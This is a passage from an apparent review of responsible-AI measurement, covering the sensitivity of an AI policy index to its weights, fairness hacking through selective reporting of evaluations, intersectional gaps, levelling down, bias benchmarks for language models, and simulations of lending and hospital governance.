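|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
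| Switzerland | 19 | 7–19 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| North Macedonia | 58 | 31–62 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

Norway comes first in all of these versions, so its lead does not come from a convenient choice of weights. China's rank in the index itself is close to the best it gets in any version, while Switzerland's is its worst and South Africa's is near its worst. The index's own weights probably favour countries that have written many AI policies over those whose strengths lie in background conditions or civil society. In the versions with simple rescaling, 65% of countries moved by ten places or fewer, and the rest moved further. Changing the weights often moves a country further than a fall from 58th to 65th, which a newspaper might report as bad news.

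Adeleke and colleagues defend the arithmetic mean on the ground that AI policy is a young field. Many countries have a zero because they have not yet addressed a topic, and a rule that penalised every zero severely would hide their progress elsewhere. They write that the "compensatory properties of arithmetic aggregation remain vital for contextualizing early-stage development". This is a reasonable argument for an index meant to encourage countries new to AI policy. A true geometric mean would give a country with good laws but no civil society activity a score of zero, the same as a country with neither.

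The argument is weaker as a reason for leaving the geometric mean out of the published ranges. A range should show how far a rank depends on disputable choices, and the team excluded one of the choices that mattered most. The ranges are useful to readers who accept that good policy can make up for an excluded civil society, but for anyone who rejects that idea, the ranks are more uncertain than the ranges show, especially in the middle of the table. To their credit, Adeleke and colleagues describe the exclusion openly and publish their data and scoring code, so a sceptic can calculate the wider ranges.

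Adams and colleagues also describe the audit as independent, which seems generous. They thank Daniela Benavente for the statistical review of the index, and she also co-wrote the methodology. This doesn't make the calculations wrong, and the audit includes unflattering results, but it falls short of a check by outsiders.

When a country lacked a background statistic, the team usually filled the gap with the average for countries of similar income in the same region. Palestine lacked 8 of the 15 statistics, and Antigua and Barbuda lacked 5. When the auditors used zeros instead, both moved by ten places or more, so their ranks may depend heavily on other countries' figures. The choice of method made little difference for most countries.

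The ranking also changed little when the auditors removed one indicator at a time. Removing low-carbon electricity had the largest effect, but it moved countries by a combined total of only 34 places in a table of 135. The ranking therefore depends much less on any single indicator than on the weights and the averaging rule.

The audit found that the indicator for policy on fairness and non-discrimination adds little. Its scores have a correlation of 0.93 with the scores for the whole area of ethics and sustainability, so a country's result on one largely predicts its result on the other. The correlation for policy on environmental impact is 0.70. The team considered giving fairness less weight and the environment more, but kept the weights equal because they are simpler to explain. Simplicity is a fair reason, but it is unrelated to which topic matters more.

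Adams and colleagues mostly avoid the scores when they present their findings. They prefer to report that 55 countries have a policy document on children's rights and AI rather than that the average score on that indicator is 28, partly because turning evidence into scores involves choices that readers may not see. The count also stays the same when the weights change. Neither the count nor the score shows whether the policies are any good.

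Adeleke and colleagues state that the index does not directly assess whether policies achieve their aims or how AI affects people's rights. On the indicator for access to redress, for example, a country can get full marks with a consultation, an enforcement body, monitoring, three programmes and a binding law that covers the whole topic and applies across sectors, even if nobody harmed by an AI system has ever obtained a remedy.

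## Experiments in which fairness scores are optimised or selectively reported

In an experiment, researchers can change both the system being scored and the scoring rules. They train a model to improve its fairness score, or pick the version that scores best out of many, and then check what else has changed. Most of these experiments use public datasets, such as census records and old loan files. They provide good evidence of what can happen to a score, but only weak evidence of how often it happens in companies.

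### One model, 28 evaluations

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, borrowed multiverse analysis from psychology. In this method, researchers list the choices an analyst could make, run every combination and report the whole spread of results. Their models used US census data to predict which people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. The team varied nine design choices, including the type of model, whether it could use race, and the decision cutoff, which gave 61,440 models. Their fairness score was the larger of the gaps between racial groups in true positive rates and in false positive rates. A score of 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is as unfair as possible.

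They then varied how they evaluated each model, without changing the models themselves. They could compare white people with everyone else, or compare all nine racial categories and take the largest gap. They could also keep or drop certain small groups, and test on everybody or on one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles or US citizens. That makes 2 × 2 × 7, or 28, evaluations per model.

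For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart, and 5.80% of the models received both a perfect 0 and the worst possible 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 on the full test data with every racial category separate, and 0 under another evaluation.

Some of the 28 evaluations are less defensible than others. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage dropping small groups, but included the option because published studies do it. Taking the largest gap among nine categories also makes the score unstable, since the smallest category held only 0.01% of the training data. If a test set contains two insured people from such a group and the model misses both, the group's true positive rate is zero, and the score may jump towards 1. Much of the spread probably comes from tiny groups like this, which a margin of error would have shown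 but a reader can't tell from a single score.

The design choice that mattered most was an apparently technical one: how developers split their data into training and test sets, which they can balance by outcome, by race, by both or by neither. This choice accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the fairness score, and its interaction with the decision cutoff accounted for another 31.3%. Simson and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with five different random seeds. Because they used only one dataset, they do not claim that the same choices matter elsewhere.

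A random 1% of the combinations identified the most important choices almost as well as the full set, so the method can be run with much less computation. Changing only the evaluation takes even less, because nobody has to retrain the model. An auditor could therefore reasonably ask a company for all 28 scores instead of one.

### Picking the best of many tests

Running many tests and publishing only the ones that come out well is a long-known problem in science, called p-hacking. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is nothing to find. With n independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five tests, 64% for 20 and 99.9% for 134.

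In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) simulated 100 people, each with 1,000 random yes-or-no characteristics, and an algorithm that was right 75% of the time for everyone, so it was unbiased by design. By chance, some characteristics still showed large gaps between people who had them and people who didn't, while others showed none. A critic could therefore present the algorithm as discriminatory, and a defender could present it as fair, by choosing which characteristic to report.

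A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. Meding and Hagendorff applied it to an American survey of medical spending, with a model that predicted how much care people would use. The survey had 134 yes-or-no characteristics, one of which was race:

| Metric | Gap by race (points) | Interval for a single test | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
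|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Selection rate | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

If an interval includes zero, chance alone could explain the gap. All three gaps were significant before the correction, but only the gap in selection rates remained significant afterwards.

The correction guards against false accusations, but an audit that corrects for 133 characteristics of little interest can miss a racial gap that a narrower audit would have found. Few people would be as suspicious of a racial gap as of one found by trawling through a survey, so it would make more sense to correct only for the handful of characteristics that the auditor had good reason to examine. Even when an interval includes zero, the groups may still differ. The corrected interval for true positive rates allows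 a gap of 33 points.

Meding and Hagendorff recommend naming the characteristics and the metric before looking at the data, preferably in a public register, as many medical researchers do with trials. They also want fairness software to calculate margins of error. As far as they knew in 2023, none of the standard packages did so by default.

Choosing among metrics is harder to police. On the same medical data, four of twelve fairness metrics indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people. Some of these gaps may be within the margin of error, but more data would not make the metrics agree, because they measure different things and some conflict mathematically. The developer has to explain why one metric suits the harm at stake, and the explanation is more convincing if the developer gives it before seeing the results.

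### A flattering split of the data

Even with one metric and one characteristic, a developer can get a better score by splitting the data again. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking* (the D is for discrimination), used the Fairlearn toolkit to train four standard types of model on Boston mortgage data, each meant to keep the gap in approval rates between men and women small. They repeated this with ten random splits into training and test data.

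| Type of model | Average gap over ten splits (points) | Gap on logistic regression's best split (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

On average, logistic regression had about twice the gap of any other model, but on one split it looked like the fairest of the four. A developer who ran only that split could have chosen it in good faith.

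The team found a similar reversal in a German credit dataset, where logistic regression had an average gap of 9.2 points but a gap of only 0.8 on its best split. This case is weaker because the other three averages were between 8.1 and 8.9, so logistic regression was only slightly worse than the rest on average.

A small calculation shows how quickly luck builds up. Suppose a model's gap averages 10 points, and varies from split to split along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. A developer who reports only the smallest gap can expect these results:

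| Splits tried | Expected smallest gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.0 |

Trying a hundred splits of the data instead of one does not make the model fairer. Reporting the average and range over all the splits removes the advantage of trying more of them.

Averaging doesn't help if the people the model is used on differ from those in the data. In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained and tested mortgage models in Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then tried them in a more rural area nearby. Logistic regression's gap rose from 8.7 points to 30.6. They also trained models to predict income in California and tried them in Tennessee. The fairest of the four in California had a gap of 3.3 points there but 11.5 in Tennessee, where it ranked third. These are brief demonstrations, and chance may explain some of the changes in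 ranking. But all eight gaps grew after the move, which is unlikely to be chance. A company that wanted to deceive an auditor could exploit this instability.

### The case for trying many models

Emily Black, the lead author of *D-Hacking*, has also argued that companies should try more models. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that many different models can be equally accurate. Suppose 50 men and 50 women deserve a loan, and a model wrongly rejects 20 of them. It might reject 4 men and 16 women, while another model rejects 10 of each. A bank that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the second model and may never find it.

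This search matters under American disparate-impact law because a company that shows a business need for its practice can still lose if there is a less discriminatory way to meet that need. The person suing usually has to identify the alternative, but rarely has the data or the code. Black, Koepke and colleagues therefore want companies to make a reasonable search before they use a model for hiring, lending or housing. They cite the independent monitor of Upstart, an online lender, who found models with smaller disparities and comparable performance after a fairly limited search. They don't promise large improvements everywhere, since a model that makes few mistakes has few to redistribute.

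A legitimate search and d-hacking can begin with the same steps, but they differ in how the developer checks the chosen model. With hindsight, someone can almost always find a model that would have scored better on data already seen, so *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) treats fresh data as essential to the comparison. The developer can search freely on one part of the data, as long as the final score comes from another part that they did not use to choose the model.

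Even on fresh data, a small improvement may be luck, because the sample is finite. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a statistical test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The test also allows for unobserved outcomes. For example, a lender learns whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Ignoring those applicants could make a model look fairer or less fair than it is.

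### Fair by sex and by race, unfair in combination

An honest score on fresh data still covers only the groups that somebody thought to compare. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a model that selects every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. It selects half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all white people. A milder version, with 100 applicants of each kind, is easier to imagine in a real company:

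| Interviewed | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| White applicants | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Total | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00 when measured by sex or race alone, but it is 0.33 between Black women and Black men, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

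This can happen unintentionally. Training a model to equalise the totals does not constrain the four numbers inside the table, and Kearns and colleagues found similar failures after applying standard methods to real data. Reducing the disparity for one characteristic can also increase it for another. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), one model reached near parity between men and women while the disparity between age groups grew.

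The obvious remedy, checking every combination of characteristics, is difficult because there are so many. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 combinations and 18 give 262,144, most of which would contain few people or none. An auditor also cannot demand fairness for every conceivable group, because any imperfect model is unfair to the "group" of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the audit to subgroups that a fairly simple rule can define from protected characteristics, such as "women over 60 with a disability".

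"Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering" proved that finding a badly treated subgroup is, in effect, a prediction problem. The auditor has to find a rule that uses only protected characteristics and predicts the model's decisions better than chance. In the worst case this is computationally hard even for simple kinds of rule, so no audit of this type can be guaranteed to catch every failure quickly. But ordinary learning software often works well in practice.

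The same idea can improve a model during training. One program, the auditor, searches for the subgroup with the largest violation, and another, the learner, adjusts the model to reduce it. These steps repeat many times. On data about crime in American communities, with 18 protected characteristics, the method roughly equalised false positive rates across a very large number of subgroups and still produced useful predictions.

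Their measure multiplies each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. The Black women in the table are a quarter of applicants, and their interview rate is 10 points below average, so their gap counts as 2.5 points. A subgroup with 1% of applicants and a 15-point gap would count as 0.15 points. The weighting makes statistical sense because rates for small groups are unreliable, but it gives the weakest protection to the smallest minorities, who may have few other ways to get noticed.

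### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

A gap says nothing about how well the model serves anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain the danger with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white patients will develop the disease:

| Version of the system | Black patients found | White patients found | Gap | Cancers missed |
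|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Flags more Black patients | 70 | 80 | 10 | 50 |
| Also flags fewer white patients | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Flags Black patients until rates match | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |

Flagging fewer white patients gives a perfect fairness score, but it leaves ten more cancers undetected and helps no Black patient. The system now misses as many cancers as it did at the start. Raising the figure for Black patients to 80 instead gives the same score with 20 fewer missed cancers, though it would send more healthy people for scans.

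Training methods tend towards the worse solution because they are designed to keep accuracy high while closing the gap. A model's predictions are least certain in borderline cases, so changing those predictions loses the least accuracy. Equalising two groups with the least loss of accuracy therefore means changing borderline predictions in both, upwards in one and downwards in the other. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved this in 2017 for well-calibrated models. Mittelstadt and colleagues see this tendency as a case of Goodhart's law. The gap is a useful warning sign, but it becomes misleading once developers use it to choose a model.

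They ran Fairlearn's introductory example, which uses census data on income, with slightly more flexible models and enforced three fairness metrics in turn. Each time, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's rate fell. An example from IBM's toolkit showed the same pattern on German credit data. Developers usually report only the gap between groups, so readers can't see who lost. These results alone don't show that the losses were unnecessary, because one group's gain sometimes requires another's loss. For example, an employer filling 50 interview slots can't interview more women without interviewing fewer men.

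*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) reported a more extreme result in image recognition. Fairness methods tested on a large collection of celebrity photographs narrowed the accuracy gaps between groups but lowered accuracy for every group, including the worst-served one. A large neural network gets almost every training picture right, so the training data contain no gap for a fairness method to correct. The gap appears only on new pictures. Damaging the model will shrink that gap, because a model that guesses at random is equally bad for every group.

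Later work found a different pattern in the tables of personal data that banks and employers use, where the disadvantaged group usually gained while the advantaged group lost. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight fairness methods on 44 tasks, including predictions of income, credit and reoffending. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions rose by a statistically large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the advantaged group's rate fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%. The results probably differ from those for photographs because the simpler models used on tables make many mistakes on their training data, and a fairness method can redistribute those mistakes.

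Chen and colleagues then applied the best method to the disadvantaged group alone. That group still gained, and the other group lost nothing. The overall rate of favourable decisions was on average only 0.01 higher than when they applied the method to everyone, or one more favourable decision per 100 applicants. A lender able to make that extra loan could use this approach, but an employer with a fixed number of jobs could not. In some countries, applying a correction to only one group might also count as direct discrimination.

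Levelling down has also appeared outside the laboratory. Under a legal settlement, Meta uses a system that evens out who sees certain advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested it with real advertisements. The system reduced disparities on the settlement's metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. A system can satisfy these metrics even if the total audience shrinks.

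### Minimum performance levels

Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for the worst-served group, because nobody can improve that figure by harming the other groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues apply the same idea during training, using what they call a minimum rate constraint. If the minimum is 70 cancers found per 100 in every group, the imaginary system passes once it finds 70 per 100 among Black patients, and finding fewer among white patients doesn't help it pass.

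On the census data, raising the minimum selection rate lifted women's rate until it matched men's, and then both rose together. Accuracy fell because the model had to change predictions made with fairly high confidence. The charts show results on the training data because the test data were too noisy. Relying on training data is a weakness, because many fairness gains fail to carry over to new people.

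*OxonFair* (2024), a free software toolkit, has made the method easier to use by letting developers set a minimum for each group and add a rule against levelling down. In one example using medical photographs of skin, the model must find at least 70% of true cases in every group.

A minimum detection rate needs to be paired with a limit on false alarms, because a system that flags everybody finds 100% of cancers in every group and is useless. Somebody must also justify setting the minimum at 70% rather than 90%, which is the usual difficulty with acceptance thresholds. And a minimum allows large gaps between groups, so a system that finds 70% of cancers in one group and 95% in another would pass. For cancer screening, many people would prefer that to finding 70% in both. They might be less tolerant of such a gap in hiring, where applicants compete for the same jobs. Publishing each group's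 rate next to the gap would let readers judge a system by either the minimum or the gap.

Strict egalitarians can defend levelling down because they think equality is good in itself, even if nobody benefits from it. Levelling down can also be a form of protest. One American county stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while a court considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian residents took this as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such reasons can justify a loss, but they object that developers of fair models almost never give one, because the loss is a by-product they haven't noticed.

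### Do bias benchmarks predict biased writing?

Comparing selection or error rates between groups works for models that answer yes or no. A language model writes text, so researchers usually measure its bias with a benchmark, often a set of short artificial prompts. A benchmark might test, for example, whether a model is more likely to continue a sentence about a nurse with "she" than with "he". Such tests are quick and easy to repeat, but few people use chatbots to complete sentences like these.

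*Bias in Language Models* (2024) examined whether three standard tests of the link between gender and occupation predict bias in more ordinary work. It built a realistic counterpart for each test, in which seven language models repeatedly wrote children's bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary customers, and exercises for people learning English. Results on the standard tests did not correspond to results on the realistic ones. The model that looked least biased on a standard test was the least biased writer about one time in seven, as often as a model chosen at random would be.

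With only seven data points, a correlation has to be above about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also covers only one type of bias. Still, a buyer who picks a model by its benchmark score needs a strong relationship, and the study found no sign of one. Anyone who publishes such a score now has the burden of showing that it predicts something outside the test.

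The realistic tasks are also proxies, though they are closer to the harm than the short artificial tests are. They measure whether a story makes the surgeon a man, but not whether a child who hears it comes to think differently about surgeons. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are out of date as a guide to how biased any current model is. Better scores from newer models on a short artificial test would not be enough to show whether that test can stand in for real use.

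### Treating groups alike when they differ

Most bias benchmarks reward a model for giving the same answer whichever group a question mentions. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that the correct answer sometimes depends on the group. For example, the American military draft applies only to men, so a model that says it applies equally to both sexes is wrong about the law.

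A benchmark of 16,000 questions in eight scenarios measures "difference awareness", a model's ability to recognise when group membership matters. Tests on ten models showed that this was a separate dimension of fairness, and that existing methods for reducing bias could backfire. Training a model to ignore group membership may therefore improve its score on an ordinary fairness benchmark while making it worse at questions where membership matters. A company that published only the ordinary score would leave out this decline.

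Wang and colleagues separate questions of fact from questions of value. Anyone can look up the answer to a factual question such as who is subject to the draft. Their value questions include whether calling a Muslim person a terrorist is more harmful than calling a girl one. Many people would say it is, but that is a judgement about stereotypes and harm, so a model that answers differently has not made a factual error. A single total for both kinds of question would mix ignorance of the law with a difference in values. They also separate out questions about mere associations between groups and traits, which need a different remedy from either.

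A low score for difference awareness could mean that a model lacks information about the relevant differences between groups, or that it has it but defaults to equal treatment. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026) supports the second explanation. Its method has the model first determine whether the groups differ in a way that matters in the situation, then decide what is fair. Across four benchmarks and ten models, some with trillions of parameters, this did significantly better than asking for a decision in one step. It also beat a one-step version that the researchers had given an advantage by simulating a leak of the test questions.

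The improvement is good evidence that the models had more relevant knowledge than their one-step answers showed, but weaker evidence about why they failed to use it. An instruction to look for differences is a strong hint that ordinary users don't give. The same hint might lead a model to find differences where none should count, for instance between two equally qualified job applicants. A useful score would have to penalise this mistake as well as missed differences, and report the two separately so that success on one could not hide failure on the other.

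## Simulations that produce or test responsible-AI scores

Experiments on public datasets score a model once, on people whose records never change. In real lending, someone who defaults will find the next loan harder to get, and someone the bank keeps refusing may stop applying, so the people a bank scores next year depend partly on whom it approves today. It would be hard to justify testing lending rules on real borrowers to see which rules hurt them, so researchers simulate the effects. Other researchers simulate a whole organisation or market and report transparency or accountability scores.

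### How a fair lending rule can lower credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a single round of lending to two groups, A and B, of which A is the disadvantaged one. The bank knows each applicant's credit score, which determines the applicant's chance of repaying, p. It sets a cutoff for each group and lends to everyone above it. In the version they ran on real credit data, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150, while a refused applicant's score stays the same. The expected change from a loan is:

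75p − 150(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the bank makes money only on people whose chance of repaying is above 80%. A bank that seeks only profit will therefore refuse some people who would probably have gained from a loan, but its lending will never lower a group's average score. That result depends on the bank's ratio of loss to gain being higher than the borrower's. A lender that recovers most of its money after a default, for instance by seizing a house, might make loans that lower a group's average score.

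Suppose that, of every 100 people in group A, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the safest first:

| Share of group A with loans | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12.0 |
| 60% | +4.5 |
| 72% | 0 |
| 80% | −3.0 |
| 100% | −10.5 |

Liu and colleagues call a graph of these figures the outcome curve. It rises while the bank is adding people who will probably repay, then falls, and eventually drops below zero. They call lending beyond the point where it drops below zero "active harm". In this example, lending to 60% does "relative harm", because the group still gains, but by less than the 10.5 points it would gain if the bank sought only profit and lent to 20%.

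Group B is better off. Of every 100 people in it, 80 have a 90% chance of repaying and 20 have a 50% chance, so the same bank would lend to 80% of them. Demographic parity forces the bank to lend to an equal share of both groups, and the most profitable share depends on how large group A is:

| Group A's share of applicants | Lending rate for both groups | Change in A's average score |
|---|---|---|
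| Under 25% | 80% | −3.0 |
| 25% to 50% | 40% | +12.0 |
| Over 50% | 20% | +10.5 |

When group A is small, the bank makes bad loans to a few people in A rather than give up good loans to many people in B. When A is larger, those bad loans cost too much, and the bank settles on a rate that happens to be best for A. When A is the majority, the bank cuts its lending to B, and A gains nothing from the rule.

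In general, demographic parity lowers group A's average score if the bank would otherwise lend to a larger share of B than of A, lending to A at B's rate would take A below zero on its outcome curve, and A is a small enough share of the population. Liu and colleagues proved a similar result for equal opportunity, which requires the bank to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay. In the example, if A were 10% of applicants, equal opportunity would lead the bank to lend to about 85% of A and lower A's average score by almost 5 points. With other score distributions, equal opportunity is the safer rule, so neither rule is always better for the disadvantaged group.

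### What happened with real credit scores

Liu and colleagues then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, treating Black people as 18% of the population and white people as 82%. The records supplied the range of scores in each group and the share of people at each score who kept up with their debts. The researchers had to assume the 75 and 150 points and the cost of a default to the bank.

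When a default cost four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of the Black group. Equal opportunity did not, and had nearly the same effect as pure profit-seeking. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the three policies lowered the average. The bank then needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it lent less to everyone, and the lending rate that both groups share under demographic parity stayed out of the harmful range. Although the data are real, whether demographic parity did harm depended on the ratio of default cost to profit, which the researchers chose.

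The model also understates the benefits of fairness rules in some situations. If a bank underestimates how well group A repays, it initially lends too little to A, so a rule that increases lending is more likely to help. The model may also understate the harm of a refusal, for example to someone who needed the loan to keep a business open.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could target the outcome directly by choosing the lending rate that raises group A's average score most without reducing profit by more than a set amount. In the invented example, the bank would lend to 40% of A, if it could afford to. But it would need a good forecast of how loans affect people's scores, which is much harder to get than a count of loans by group.

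### Many rounds of lending

Simulating one round of lending can't show whether a small harm fades or builds up. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes a Google simulator that D'Amour and colleagues used to repeat the lending decision many times. Each repayment or default changed the credit scores the bank saw next. A bank that followed equal opportunity sometimes set a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group. That group received significantly more loans than it did from a profit-seeking bank, but more of its members defaulted, and the gap in credit scores between the groups widened. Whether the rule helped depends on whether one measures welfare by loans or by credit scores, and the simulation can't determine which measure is right.

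The same work found that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity in every round and still fail it overall. Suppose a bank approves 40% of the people who would repay in the first year and 80% in the second, with the same rates for both groups:

| | Would repay, year 1 | Approved (40%) | Would repay, year 2 | Approved (80%) | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 120 | 100 | 80 | 200 of 400 (50%) |
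| Group B | 100 | 40 | 300 | 240 | 280 of 400 (70%) |

An auditor who checked each year separately would find no gap, but one who pooled the years would find a gap of 20 points. Both results would be correct. The pooled gap appears because most of group A's good applicants applied in the year when the bank was strict.

*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) reports, from theory and simulation, that chance alone pulls two groups apart for a while after they reach parity, even when they have equal advantages. If one group has a very small advantage that works through its social network, the gap can become permanent. A company that reaches demographic parity once would therefore have to keep checking that it still holds.

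### When refused applicants stop applying

Many long-term models assume that people keep applying however the lender treats them. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, built a lending simulator in which a group that the lender often refuses gradually applies less. The lender is a program that learns by trial and error to maximise its average profit minus a penalty:

profit − γ × (gap between the groups)

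The weight γ (gamma) rises while the gap is too large and falls once the lender has closed it. In one version, the gap is the difference between the groups' approval rates among people who would repay, which is equal opportunity again. In the other, it is the difference in the groups' average wealth.

The lender trained on approval rates closed the approval gap early. The penalty then had no effect, and the lender behaved like an ordinary profit-seeking bank. Between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. The lender trained on wealth closed the wealth gap, served nearly everyone and kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit. Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term fairness requires equal outcomes as well as equal decisions.

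That conclusion depends heavily on how the simulator treats a default. Borrowers who repay become richer, but those who default lose no wealth. Lending therefore can't make a borrower poorer, which rules out the harm that worried Liu and colleagues, the damage from loans people can't repay. Under that assumption, the more generous lender naturally looks better for borrowers. If a default harmed borrowers even a fraction as much as it does in the earlier model, serving nearly everyone might hurt some of them badly.

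In Google's simulator, equal opportunity leads to too many loans for the disadvantaged group, while in this one it leaves too many people without loans. Both results can follow correctly from their assumptions, and more runs of either simulator would not show which assumptions are closer to the truth. Finding out would require records of what happens to actual borrowers after they default and of how refused applicants behave.

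The effects of a fairness constraint can also depend on how people react to approval. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* describes a 2020 conference paper in which the same constraint can have opposite effects in different settings. It helps if approval mainly helps people get ahead, but not if approval mainly weakens their motivation to improve. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, also lets applicants drop out after seeing how the lender treats them and their peers.

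Researchers can reduce the guesswork by basing their assumptions on existing studies of the system they simulate. *FairSense* (2025) did this for lending, opioid risk scores and predictive policing, and describes its results as a "what-if" analysis whose validity depends on how closely the simulated environment resembles the real one. Such simulations can show which assumption matters most, and so which to measure first. Simulations have also shown that imposing fairness at each round may fail to produce it over the full period, and may even harm the disadvantaged group, as *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) reports from a range of earlier work. A single plausible model in which this happens is enough to disprove that a good fairness score guarantees a good long-term result.

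### Ten simulated decisions

Simulations can also produce the scores themselves. In an invented example, a benefits office has software that gives each claim a risk score. The software pays claims below 0.7 automatically. It holds any claim at or above 0.7, assigns it to a named official and writes a log entry. Ten claims arrive:

- Group A: 0.15, 0.35, 0.55, 0.72, 0.85
- Group B: 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.62, 0.91

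Fairness is the impact ratio for automatic payment, transparency is the share of decisions logged, and accountability is the share of decisions with a named official. The headline score is the unweighted average of the three.

| | Cutoff 0.7 | Cutoff 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid automatically, group A | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Paid automatically, group B | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Fairness | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Transparency | 0.30 | 0.40 |
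| Accountability | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Headline score | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Lowering the cutoff raises the headline score by a third but affects only one person, the group B claimant with a risk of 0.62, who now has to wait. That delay improves all three measures. The claimant might benefit from a careful review, but the code doesn't represent the quality of the official's decision. If the software had logged every claim, transparency would have been 1.00 at either cutoff.

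*Agentic AI-enhanced digital twins for Smart City civil infrastructure* tests software that manages simulated city infrastructure. It reports a "justified decision rate", the share of decision cycles for which the system created a valid record of the data, the evidence and the action taken. An unnecessary bridge closure would count as justified if the software recorded it properly.

Averaging can also hide a low score. *Recursive Knowledge Synthesis for Multi-LLM Systems* (2026) describes a group of language models that check one another's reasoning. Its transparency score is the plain average of an explainability score and a traceability score, and outputs below 0.7 are re-evaluated. An output with perfect traceability can therefore avoid re-evaluation with an explainability score of only 0.4.

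*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market of six AI providers over 40 rounds. Each provider's published benchmark score is the higher of its previous score and a new, slightly random measurement, so it can rise but never fall. If a provider takes the test every round, its true ability stays at 0.50, and the measurements have a standard deviation of 0.05, its published score will be about 0.58 after ten rounds and 0.61 after 40. This may be a fair picture of companies that publish only their best results, but rising scores in such a market are not a finding about AI.

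### Accountability in a simulated hospital

Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, simulated hospitals that use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as scheduling patients or checking insurance). The small, medium and large hospitals started with 4, 10 and 22 agents, and each simulation covered six months. The researchers tested each hospital under four arrangements: no governance, a simple register of agents, a generic risk-management scheme, and their own five-part scheme. They ran every combination 1,000 times.

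Accountability in this simulation is mainly the share of agents with a named owner. Transparency is the share of tool calls (an agent's uses of other software) for which the system logged a policy decision. There is no measure of fairness between groups of patients. Instead of averaging, Prakash and colleagues require a hospital to meet all seven of their cutoffs before it counts as "managed", the second of four levels. These are the average results for the medium hospital in the sixth month:

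| Measure | Cutoff for "managed" | Researchers' scheme | Generic scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | at least 80% | 89.4% | 76.5% |
| Tool calls logged | at least 60% | 86.5% | 54.9% |
| Days to cancel an old agent's access | at most 14 | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| Agents running without an owner or approval | at most 10% | 6.4% | 12.4% |
| Workflows limited to necessary patient data | at least 60% | 71.7% | 40.5% |
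| Agents outside approved settings | at most 15% | 14.6% | 27.3% |
| Incidents per agent per month | at most 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

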